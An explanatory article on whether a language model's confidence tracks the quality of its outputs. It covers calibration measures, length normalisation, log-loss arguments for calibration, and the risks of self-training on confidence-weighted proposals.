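# Model confidence as a proxy for output quality, and what its errors cost in training

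## Confidence, calibration and training on a model's own outputs

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and people often use those probabilities to judge how good an answer is. A measure of *confidence* is any number from a model used to indicate how certain the model is about an output. *Quality* is how good the output is by a standard outside the model, such as whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests. For a question with a right answer, quality is the probability that the output is correct.

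A model's confidence is easy to estimate because the model has usually computed the necessary values by the time the answer appears. Assessing quality requires a marker, a test suite or a careful reader. Developers are therefore tempted to use confidence as a substitute for quality, both when they decide whether to trust an answer and when they choose which outputs a model should train on next. Errors do more harm in the second case, because training on a bad answer makes the model more likely to produce it again.

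### From token probabilities to a score for the whole output

Text comes out of a model one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything produced so far. The software draws one token, appends it and repeats the step. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that came up gives the *sequence probability* of an output y of T tokens for a prompt x:

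p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France and the model outputs "It is Paris", three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The sequence probability is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. The first token accounts for most of the reduction, and its low probability reflects uncertainty about wording rather than about the capital, since the model could just as well have begun with "Paris" or "The capital". If the output continues with a comma and "France", each with probability 0.9, the sequence probability drops to 0.29. The longer answer is just as correct, but each added token multiplies the probability by a factor below one.

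The usual remedy is *length normalisation*, which takes the T-th root of the product, p(y | x)^(1/T). This is equivalent to averaging the log probabilities of the tokens instead of summing them. (Perplexity, also common in this literature, is one divided by that root.) The three-token answer now scores 0.71 and the five-token answer 0.78. The longer answer used to score lower and now scores higher, again with no change in what it claims, because two easy tokens at the end raise the average that a hard token at the start had lowered.

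Real models show the same reversal. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 2,000 random examples from each of several datasets for translation, summarisation and school arithmetic, and fitted a straight line to the model's uncertainty against output length. Uncertainty rose with length when measured by sequence probability, but fell when measured per token. Translation quality hardly varied with length.

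Arithmetic was different, since harder problems need longer working and accuracy fell as outputs lengthened. On such a task, the raw product's bias against long outputs is partly justified. Consistent with this, *TokUR* (2025) found in its reasoning tests that length normalisation made log-likelihood worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Output length alone, with shorter outputs counted as more confident, was competitive with purpose-built measures. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) points out another weakness of the average, which is that one unusual word can lower the score of an answer whose other tokens were all near certain.

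### Confidence in the answer and not the wording

Both numbers above apply to a particular string of words, but a user mostly cares about the answer it contains. *Answer-level confidence* is the share of sampled outputs that give the same final answer or have the same meaning. A correct response can be worded in many equivalent ways, and the model spreads its probability over all of them, as Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* with the example of Germany's capital. Answer-level confidence deals with this by counting "It is Paris" and "Paris, France" as the same answer. It requires many samples per question, and agreement between samples doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time (*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, 2025).

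*P(True)* is the probability a model gives to its own proposed answer being true, when a prompt shows it the answer and asks whether it is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced this measure in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They also trained models to predict *P(IK)*, for "I know", which is the probability of getting a question right and doesn't require a proposed answer.

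*Verbalised confidence* is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. For instance, *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model its full response and asks for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain).

These measures can disagree within a single model. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared P(True) and verbalised confidence in the same question-and-answer dialogues. P(True) was good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. It barely changed when the user asked again or agreed, and changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer. Verbalised confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it followed the number of turns in the conversation rather than the evidence.

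### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence measure is *calibrated* when it matches how often the outputs are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example that if a model makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1. Calibration is a property of a set of outputs, and it can hold without anyone knowing which individual answers are right.

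No finite batch has enough outputs at exactly 0.8, or at any other exact value, so researchers sort outputs into bins of similar confidence. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, averaged over the bins with each one weighted by its share of the outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, and n is the total number of outputs. Ten invented outputs, sorted into three bins of equal width, illustrate the calculation.

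| Bin | Outputs: confidence and result | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.67 | 0.95 right, 0.95 right, 0.90 right, 0.80 wrong | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.65 right, 0.65 wrong, 0.60 right, 0.50 wrong | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Below 0.33 | 0.30 right, 0.20 wrong | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15. Confidence is too high in the top two bins and too low in the bottom one, and ECE adds up the gaps regardless of direction. It also depends on the choice of bins. If all ten outputs go into one bin, the mean confidence is 0.65 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE is only 0.05. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner) shows that small test sets inflate the estimate, most of all for models whose true calibration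 is good.

If all ten confidences in the table were replaced with 0.60, the model would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because six of the ten outputs are right. But its confidences could not be used to tell a good output from a bad one.

The flat 60% lacks *discrimination*, the ability to rank correct outputs above incorrect ones. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect output. The correct output has higher confidence in 17 pairs and ties in one, so AUROC is 17.5 / 24, or 0.73. The flat 60% ties in all 24 pairs and scores 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the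 confidences, so halving every confidence in the table would leave it at 0.73, even though the confidences would then be much too low.

The *Brier score* depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better, and a confidence of 50% on everything scores 0.25. The outputs in the table score 0.214 and the flat 60% scores 0.24, so the flat model is worse by Brier score even though it is better by ECE. The decomposition that Gruber and Buettner discuss explains why. A Brier score equals the uncertainty in the outcomes, minus a sharpness term (how far the success rate differs between confidence levels), plus a calibration error. For the flat model the last two terms are zero, which leaves only the uncertainty, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

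Some real models' stated confidence varies little between answers. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong. Such confidence is also miscalibrated unless nearly all their answers are right.

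The choice of confidence measure can matter about as much as the choice of model, so a claim that a model is well calibrated is incomplete without the measure used. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) computed ECE for several measures on ARC-Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice science questions. For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the summed log-likelihood of an answer gave 0.576, the per-token average 0.383, and a P(True)-style check between 0.320 and 0.339 depending on the prompt. For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, averaging made no real difference (0.131 against 0.134), while the P(True)-style check lowered ECE to between 0.064 and 0.080.

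Developers seldom publish calibration figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none covered calibration. They offer this as an illustration, not a complete survey. The gap matters more because later training can disturb a model's initial calibration.

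### Training on proposals

Much of a language model's later training uses text that the model itself has written. The model receives a prompt and produces several candidate outputs, called *proposals*. The developer scores each proposal, keeps the high-scoring ones or gives them more weight, and trains the model on the result. The process can then be repeated with the updated model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes these steps for rejection sampling, where the score comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which outputs people prefer. The whole family of methods can be called *proposal-based training*, and it takes three common forms.

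The simplest way to train a model on its own outputs is best-of-N fine-tuning, which draws N outputs for each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score, and trains the model to imitate it. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) describes this method as sound in theory but wasteful of data, and reports only a marginal improvement from it. A similar method keeps every output that passes a check and drops the rest. *WHALE* (2026) does this in rounds, using a verifier to accept or reject each output and drawing new outputs from the updated model every round.

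Keeping or dropping an example gives it a weight of one or zero. The second form uses the score itself as the weight, so that an output with a score of 0.9 counts three times as much as one with 0.3. For positive scores, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, write the quantity to maximise as

J(π) = Σ μ(y) R(y) log π(y)

where μ is the distribution the proposals came from, R(y) is the score of output y, and π is the model in training. A model with enough capacity maximises this by matching μ(y) × R(y), rescaled to sum to one. In other words, training pulls the model towards its own proposals reweighted by the score, and the target depends on whether that score is quality or confidence. Le Roux and colleagues place three well-known methods, STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, in this pattern of training on a model's own filtered outputs.

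In the third form, the score is used as a reward in reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms of this kind, samples an output from the current model and changes the parameters in the direction that makes this output more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward R(y). A negative reward makes the output less probable, so the model can also learn from its failures. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), the practical advantage is that every sample can contribute to training, whereas rejection sampling discards most of the samples it generates.

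*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) compares several of these options, using Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and 16 samples for each problem in a mathematics dataset. One version of the model trained on the best sample, another on samples redrawn in proportion to a verifier's scores, and a third on the answer that the majority of the 16 had given. All three improved on the original model when the test allowed several attempts and kept the best, though a reinforcement-learning method designed for that test beat them all. Of the three, only the majority version chose its training examples by answer-level confidence instead of a verifier.

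### Confidence in place of quality

To see how training changes when the score is confidence instead of quality, suppose, a little artificially, that the ten outputs in the table are proposals for one prompt. Six are right, so if all ten are weighted equally, 60% of the training material is correct. Keeping only the outputs that a perfect checker accepts would raise that share to 100%, while keeping the four with the highest confidence raises it to 75%. Weighting all ten by confidence gives correct outputs 4.35 of a total weight of 6.5, or 67%. Giving every output a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but weighting by it leaves the share at 60%. If confidence is the reward, training reinforces the wrong output at 0.80 more strongly than the right one at 0.30.

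How much calibration matters depends on how training uses the confidence scores. Keeping the best of N outputs uses only the order of the scores, so poor calibration does no damage as long as the ranking is good. When the scores are used as weights or rewards, their size matters too, and a score that is twice too high for one kind of output doubles its influence. A good AUROC on a benchmark is also less reassuring than it looks, because it pools answers to many different questions, while the training loop selects among answers to the same question. Confidence that only separated easy questions from hard ones would have a respectable AUROC but would not help with that selection.

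In a position paper without experiments, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a miscalibrated generator produces confident errors that a model then learns in the next round of training. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a related case, in which one model scores the work of others, in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*. They collected 16,000 worked solutions to 800 mathematics problems from four large models and chose which to keep using the average log-probability under a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. This method favoured solutions with long reasoning steps.

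The cause is the same dilution that raised the score of "It is Paris, France". The first token of a step tends to be improbable because the reasoning could go in many directions from there, and this lowers the average less in a long step than in a short one. In one example, an 8-token step averages a log-probability of −2.15 and a 67-token step −0.41, although both open with a very unlikely word. Leaving first tokens out of the average improved accuracy after training by about 6.3% over the strongest earlier method of this type, and using a regression to remove their influence improved it by about 9.1%.

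## The view that confidence tracks correctness

The case for trusting a model's confidence is strongest for base models, which are trained only to predict the next token. That training penalises probabilities that are too high or too low, so a well-trained base model should be calibrated on text like its training data. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from tokens to answers. In the paper's experiments, when about 70% of a base model's samples agree on an answer, that answer tends to be right about 70% of the time.

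### What log loss rewards

Base models learn by reducing *log loss*, also called cross-entropy. At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

Log loss is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. Suppose a sentence continues with "Paris" 60% of the time and with "Lyon" otherwise. A model that assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.3 has an average loss of −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696. The loss is 0.693 if the model assigns "Paris" 0.5, and it reaches its minimum of 0.673 at the true probability of 0.6.

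A model that matched the true probabilities everywhere would be calibrated, but no real model does. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) studies models that are still far from that optimum. It starts from the fact that a predictor for yes/no questions is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its predictions would lower its expected loss. A relabelling is a rule that changes a prediction based only on its value, such as "whenever the prediction is 0.7, change it to 0.6".

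If the predictor is calibrated, the event happens in 70% of the cases where it predicts 0.7. Because the loss is proper, 0.7 is the best single number for that group, so relabelling can't lower the loss. If the event happens in only 60% of those cases, changing 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the loss on that group without affecting any other group. The proof doesn't require the predictor to be accurate.

The argument also depends on training removing these easy gains. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that a deep network could carry out a simple relabelling with a few extra layers, so a network trained until such gains have run out should be close to calibrated. They also prove a graded version of the equivalence. When adjustments must change gradually with the prediction, the amount by which they could still reduce the loss bounds the calibration error from above and below.

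Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a related derivation for whole texts. Pick a threshold, and let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above it. Multiply the probability of everything in A by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(A) log s + log(1 + (s − 1) p̂(A))

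where p(A) is the share of training text that falls in A, and p̂(A) is the share of the model's own output that does. At s = 1 the slope is p̂(A) − p(A). If the model produces these texts more often than they occur in the data, the slope is positive and a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. A model that training has brought to a minimum with respect to s must therefore have equal shares. This is a weak form of calibration, since it involves a single threshold and even a model that gives every text the same probability satisfies it.

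The same paper shows that calibration doesn't prevent errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Confidence can still track correctness, as long as it is low on those questions. A model with no information about someone's birthday could spread its probability over all the dates in the year. It would then almost always be wrong, but it would have very little confidence in any one date.

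### Which adjustments the argument covers

Minimising log loss doesn't guarantee calibration for every kind of model. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes/no data. Half of the cases are "no", with a measurement x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are "yes", with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of "yes" is 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. An S-shaped curve can't match these jumps, and the curve with the lowest log loss is severely miscalibrated. Predicting 0.5 for every case would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

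Relabelling the curve's predictions would turn them into the staircase and lower the loss, but logistic regression can't produce the relabelled version, so training never finds it. The argument therefore covers only adjustments that the model can represent and that training can reach. Large neural networks can represent many more such adjustments than logistic regression, which is why Błasiok and colleagues think the argument works for language models.

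The gains also have to be absent on new data, while training lowers the loss on the training data. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the image classifiers of the time were poorly calibrated, even though they were trained with log loss. Błasiok and colleagues attribute this to small datasets, which the classifiers fitted so closely that the training loss was a poor guide to the loss on new images. Many large language models are trained on each piece of text only once, so their losses on training text and new text are nearly the same. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language-model developers monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers cared more about the error rate and often kept training after the held-out loss began to rise.

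### When one token is the whole answer

The argument applies most directly to multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and the model's confidence in it is the probability of that token. Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022 on Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The questions came from several collections, including BIG-Bench, a large and varied set of tasks, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. The largest models were well calibrated on all of them. Calibration improved with model size, and also when the prompt contained a few solved examples. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that it was also well calibrated before reinforcement learning.

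These results depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Comparing the listed options was easier for the models than judging whether any of them was right.

Models judged a single answer better when the prompt asked directly whether it was true. On BIG-Bench answers, the largest model was well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence near 0% and 100%. Models found it harder to judge their own sampled answers, a task measured by P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) mostly stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC.

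Showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them helped it judge short answers, but helped less with code and worked mathematics. Models of every size also found smaller models' samples easier to judge, so scoring its own proposals is harder for a model than scoring a weaker model's work. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were still right much more often than the average answer, and the difference grew with model size.

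### From tokens to meanings

Kadavath and colleagues thought it crucial that the model saw the options before answering, because otherwise it would split its probability between different wordings of the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring answer-level confidence. They draw 50 samples for each question and use a *collapsing function* to assign each sample to an answer class. For mathematics, the function mostly just extracts the final answer, while for trivia a second language model extracts the answers and groups those that mean the same. Confidence is the share of samples in the largest class, and the model's answer counts as correct if that class matches the reference answer.

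The relabelling argument also works here with a different adjustment. Suppose that on questions where the model's confidence is 70%, only 60% of its top answers are right. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every output that gives the top answer by a factor e^τ, where τ depends only on the confidence, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Lowering the confidence from 70% to 60% takes a factor of 0.64. To first order, such an adjustment changes the loss by the average of τ × (confidence − accuracy). If accuracy differs from confidence at any level, some choice of τ lowers the loss. If the two agree at every level, the first-order change is zero, and because the loss is convex in the size of the adjustment, no adjustment lowers it. The model is therefore calibrated on its top answers exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss.

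In an approximate version of this theorem for log loss, if confidence and accuracy differ by c on average, some adjustment lowers the loss by at least 2c² per question. For an average gap of 0.10, the guaranteed reduction is 0.02, but for a gap of 0.02 it is only 0.0008. Training could therefore leave small miscalibrations in place with almost no increase in loss.

A language model has to make the adjustment one token at a time, and this is where the theory makes a real demand on it. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the probability of each possible next token must be multiplied by

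1 + (e^τ − 1) × g

and then rescaled, where g is the probability that the output will end up giving the top answer if that token comes next. Suppose the top answer is Paris. If the next token is "Paris", g is close to 1 and the factor is 0.64. If it is "Rome", g is close to 0 and the factor is 1. If it is "The", which leaves the chance of ending at Paris at 70%, the factor is 0.75. To apply these factors from the first token, the model needs a good estimate of how its own answers will be distributed before it has written anything. It doesn't need to have the right answer.

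Nakkiran and colleagues call the whole mechanism a conjecture. They fully prove that calibration is equivalent to the absence of useful adjustments. They prove only weaker versions of the other two steps, which are that a model able to predict its own answers can easily learn the adjustments, and that pretraining leaves no easy gains.

### Where the predictions held

The theory predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly. Training on rewards or preferences doesn't minimise log loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards, though it doesn't rule it out. The theory also predicts poor calibration when a model writes out its reasoning before answering (*chain-of-thought*). The model needs this reasoning to reach its final answer, so it can't predict that answer from the question alone.

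Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets (GSM8K, at school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two trivia datasets (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Depending on the prompt, the models gave a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics, a chain of thought. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, with either a short answer or a full sentence. The calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, are typical of the pattern.

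| Model and response style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain-of-thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, chain-of-thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The figures around 0.95 look too bad to be overconfidence alone. They require samples that nearly all agree and are nearly always wrong, so a problem with the short-answer format may be part of the cause. The full-sentence figures, at about 0.5, are still far worse than the base models'. Within the Mistral family, a model fine-tuned on demonstrations with log loss stayed better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences. That fits the theory, although three related models are thin evidence.

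With chain-of-thought, base models were underconfident on GSM8K. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. A developer who only wanted the best answer to each question would lose little from this underconfidence. Post-trained models with chain-of-thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

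Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause more directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small adapter (a limited set of extra weights) to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. They did this for three response styles on GSM8K, which gave 15 cases. Where the adapter predicted the answers well, the original model was well calibrated. Only the chain-of-thought cases and the smallest model answering in full sentences combined poor prediction with high calibration error. Because the adapter learns only from the model's samples, this test could indicate whether a model is likely to be calibrated on a set of questions for which nobody has the answers. So far the evidence for that use comes from one dataset and one model family.

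These results differ from the 2022 findings in two ways. Base models were calibrated on open-ended questions, without seeing any answer options. Their calibration also didn't depend on size, since models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, and accuracy did not correlate with calibration error. The 2022 finding about size concerns a different measure, so the two don't contradict each other.

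Other researchers use base models as a reference. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to calibrate the post-trained one, and describes an earlier method, DACA, that rescales a post-trained model's probabilities to approximate those of its base model. But the evidence on confidence measured over the meanings of answers is still at an early stage. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) calls the calibration of such measures underexplored. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) argues that existing sampling methods rely on task-specific rules for extracting answers, so a different rule could give a different confidence.

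A more serious restriction for training is that the theory and experiments cover only the most common answer to each question. A method that weights all its proposals by confidence also relies on the model's confidence in the second and third most common answers. Nakkiran and colleagues think calibration across all answer classes is too much to expect in general, because it involves a family of adjustments too large for a model to learn from samples.

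### Why a new task can break calibration

Calibration is measured on average, so overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others. Suppose a model's confidence is 70% on equal numbers of chemistry and local-history questions, and it gets 90% of the chemistry and 50% of the history right. It is perfectly calibrated on the mixture, but on a task made up only of local history, its confidence is 20 points too high.

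Training partly discourages this. If the model can tell the two subjects apart, it can use 90% for one and 50% for the other, which in this example lowers the average log loss from 0.61 to 0.51. Nakkiran and colleagues use this point to explain how one model can be calibrated on several datasets at once, a property known as *multicalibration*. The model must distinguish between kinds of question as well as predict its own answers. The four datasets in their study are easy to tell apart, but easy and deceptively hard questions within one subject may not be, so errors there can still cancel out.

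The log-loss argument gives no guarantee for questions unlike anything in the training data. The theory covers only the distribution the model was trained on, and developers don't pretrain models on GSM8K alone. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore assume that pretraining data is broad enough for a model to behave as if it had been trained on each test set. This assumption must hold for the prompt as well as the question. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in training text and which some models can get wrong.

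Kadavath and colleagues measured how a confidence estimate performs on new tasks. They trained the 52-billion-parameter model to predict P(IK), the probability of answering a question correctly, using log loss and 30 sampled answers per question. They trained one version only on trivia and another on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They did not train either version on GSM8K.

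| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

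The trivia-only version was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On arithmetic it still ranked questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the version that had trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Broader training helped on GSM8K too, though it turned underconfidence into overconfidence. (The Brier scores for GSM8K look better than they should, because the model failed most of the questions and low predictions were usually safe.)

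Log loss also rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. If most of the training text repeats a misconception, a model with the lowest possible loss will repeat it with high confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect their results to fail on TruthfulQA, though they did not test this. Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration on that dataset, but their models chose from listed options, and it is unclear whether the result would hold for models writing their own answers.

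## The view that a model can learn from the outputs it finds most likely

A model with badly calibrated confidence could still learn from its own outputs, as long as the outputs it finds more likely tend to be better. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) built a theory of self-training on this condition in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They call the process *sharpening*, because training moves a model's probability towards the outputs that already score highest under the model. The theory gives the number of samples this takes. It assumes, without trying to prove, that the highest-scoring output is good.

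### Why self-training can help at all

From 2022 on, several teams had reported gains from self-training without outside feedback. These gains seemed surprising because the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that no processing of a model's outputs can create information the model lacked. Huang and colleagues explain the gains as computational, arguing that the model already contains the information but ordinary sampling seldom brings it out.

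Scoring an output takes little compute, but finding the highest-scoring one means searching over all possible sequences. Choosing the likeliest token at each step (*greedy decoding*) can miss it. Suppose an answer opens with "Let" with probability 0.6 or "Since" with probability 0.4. "Let" has five possible continuations with probability 0.2 each, while "Since" has one with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Greedy decoding picks "Let" and ends with an output of probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The likeliest output starts with "Since" and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

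Huang and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard, so no method can do it efficiently in every case unless many other problems believed to be hard can also be solved efficiently. Their proof constructs a simple token-by-token model whose most likely output solves max-cut, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. This is a worst-case result, and typical prompts may be much easier. Drawing many samples and keeping the most likely one is an approximate search. Training on the result stores it in the model's weights, so the model can then produce in one attempt what previously took many.

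The same reasoning applies to any score that is easier to compute than to maximise. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) says that a *generation-verification gap* exists when a verifier that picks one of several sampled answers is right more often than a single sample. With majority voting as the verifier, three of its test datasets showed such a gap. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines the gap as the improvement in average quality from reweighting outputs by the verifier's scores. By that measure, the ten invented outputs in the earlier table have a gap of seven points, because weighting them by confidence raised the correct share from 60% to 67%. A gap requires outputs that vary, so a model that always decodes greedily can't have one. The scores must also be informative about quality, and the hardness proof doesn't address whether they are.

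### The likeliest output and how often it appears

The theorems use the simplest score, the log of the sequence probability, which Huang and colleagues call the *self-reward*:

r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

Here π is the model before sharpening, which may already have had post-training. Let y\*(x) be the output with the highest self-reward for prompt x. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y\*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ for at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the model must give the most likely output at least 90% of the probability on at least 90% of prompts. In practice, a probability just over half is enough, because greedy decoding always finds an output with more than half of the probability.

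Sampling can only find y\* if the model produces it now and then. The *coverage coefficient* measures how rare it is:

C = average over prompts of 1 / π(y\*(x) | x)

If y\* has probability 0.02, seeing it once takes 50 samples on average. A batch of 50 still misses it 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), and cutting that risk to 5% takes about 150 samples. In general, log(1/ρ) / π(y\* | x) samples are enough to keep the chance of a miss below ρ.

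Because C averages the reciprocals, the prompts with the rarest y\* dominate it. If y\* has probability 0.5 on half of the prompts and 0.001 on the rest, C is 501. C also tends to grow quickly with output length. An output of 200 tokens with probability 0.95 each has a sequence probability of about 0.000035, so it would appear about once in 28,500 samples. Huang and colleagues therefore also state their results for a looser target, which accepts any output nearly as likely as the most likely one. If there are many such outputs, their combined probability can be high enough for sampling to find one.

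### Fine-tuning on the likeliest of N

The first of their two algorithms is best-of-N fine-tuning on n prompts, with likelihood as the score. With N = N\* log(2/δ), the share of prompts on which the trained model still gives y\* less than 1 − δ is, up to a constant factor, at most

log(|Π| / ρ) / (δn) + C / N\*

where |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from and ρ is the chance that the guarantee fails. More prompts reduce the first term, and more samples per prompt reduce the second. To bring both below ε, n must grow like 1/(δε) and N\* like C/ε, so the total number of samples grows like C/(δε²). Halving the share of failures takes four times as many samples.

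No algorithm can do much better if it only draws samples and reads their probabilities, with the same N for every prompt. Huang and colleagues construct families of models for which any such algorithm needs about C log|Π| / ε² samples, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

Letting N vary between prompts avoids this limit. In the adaptive version, sampling stops once the number of draws reaches log(2/δ) divided by the highest probability seen so far. For δ = 0.1, that is 6 draws if the most likely output so far has probability 0.5, and 150 if it has probability 0.02. The total number of draws then grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and a matching lower bound shows that this dependence is the best possible.

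The upper bounds also assume that some model in the class can represent the best-of-N outputs, and this assumption can fail. Huang and colleagues give an example with two-token outputs in which y\* is unique, yet no model of the given type can assign it more than half the probability. Sharpening by search at the time of use avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged.

### Regularised reinforcement learning and the margin condition

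The second algorithm trains a new model q to produce outputs that the original model π finds likely, with a penalty for moving away from π. It maximises

E_q[log π(y | x)] − β KL(q ‖ π)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The best q is proportional to π(y | x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Take three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, the method squares the probabilities and rescales them, which lifts the first output to 0.66. With β = 0.25 it takes fifth powers, and the first output reaches 0.92.

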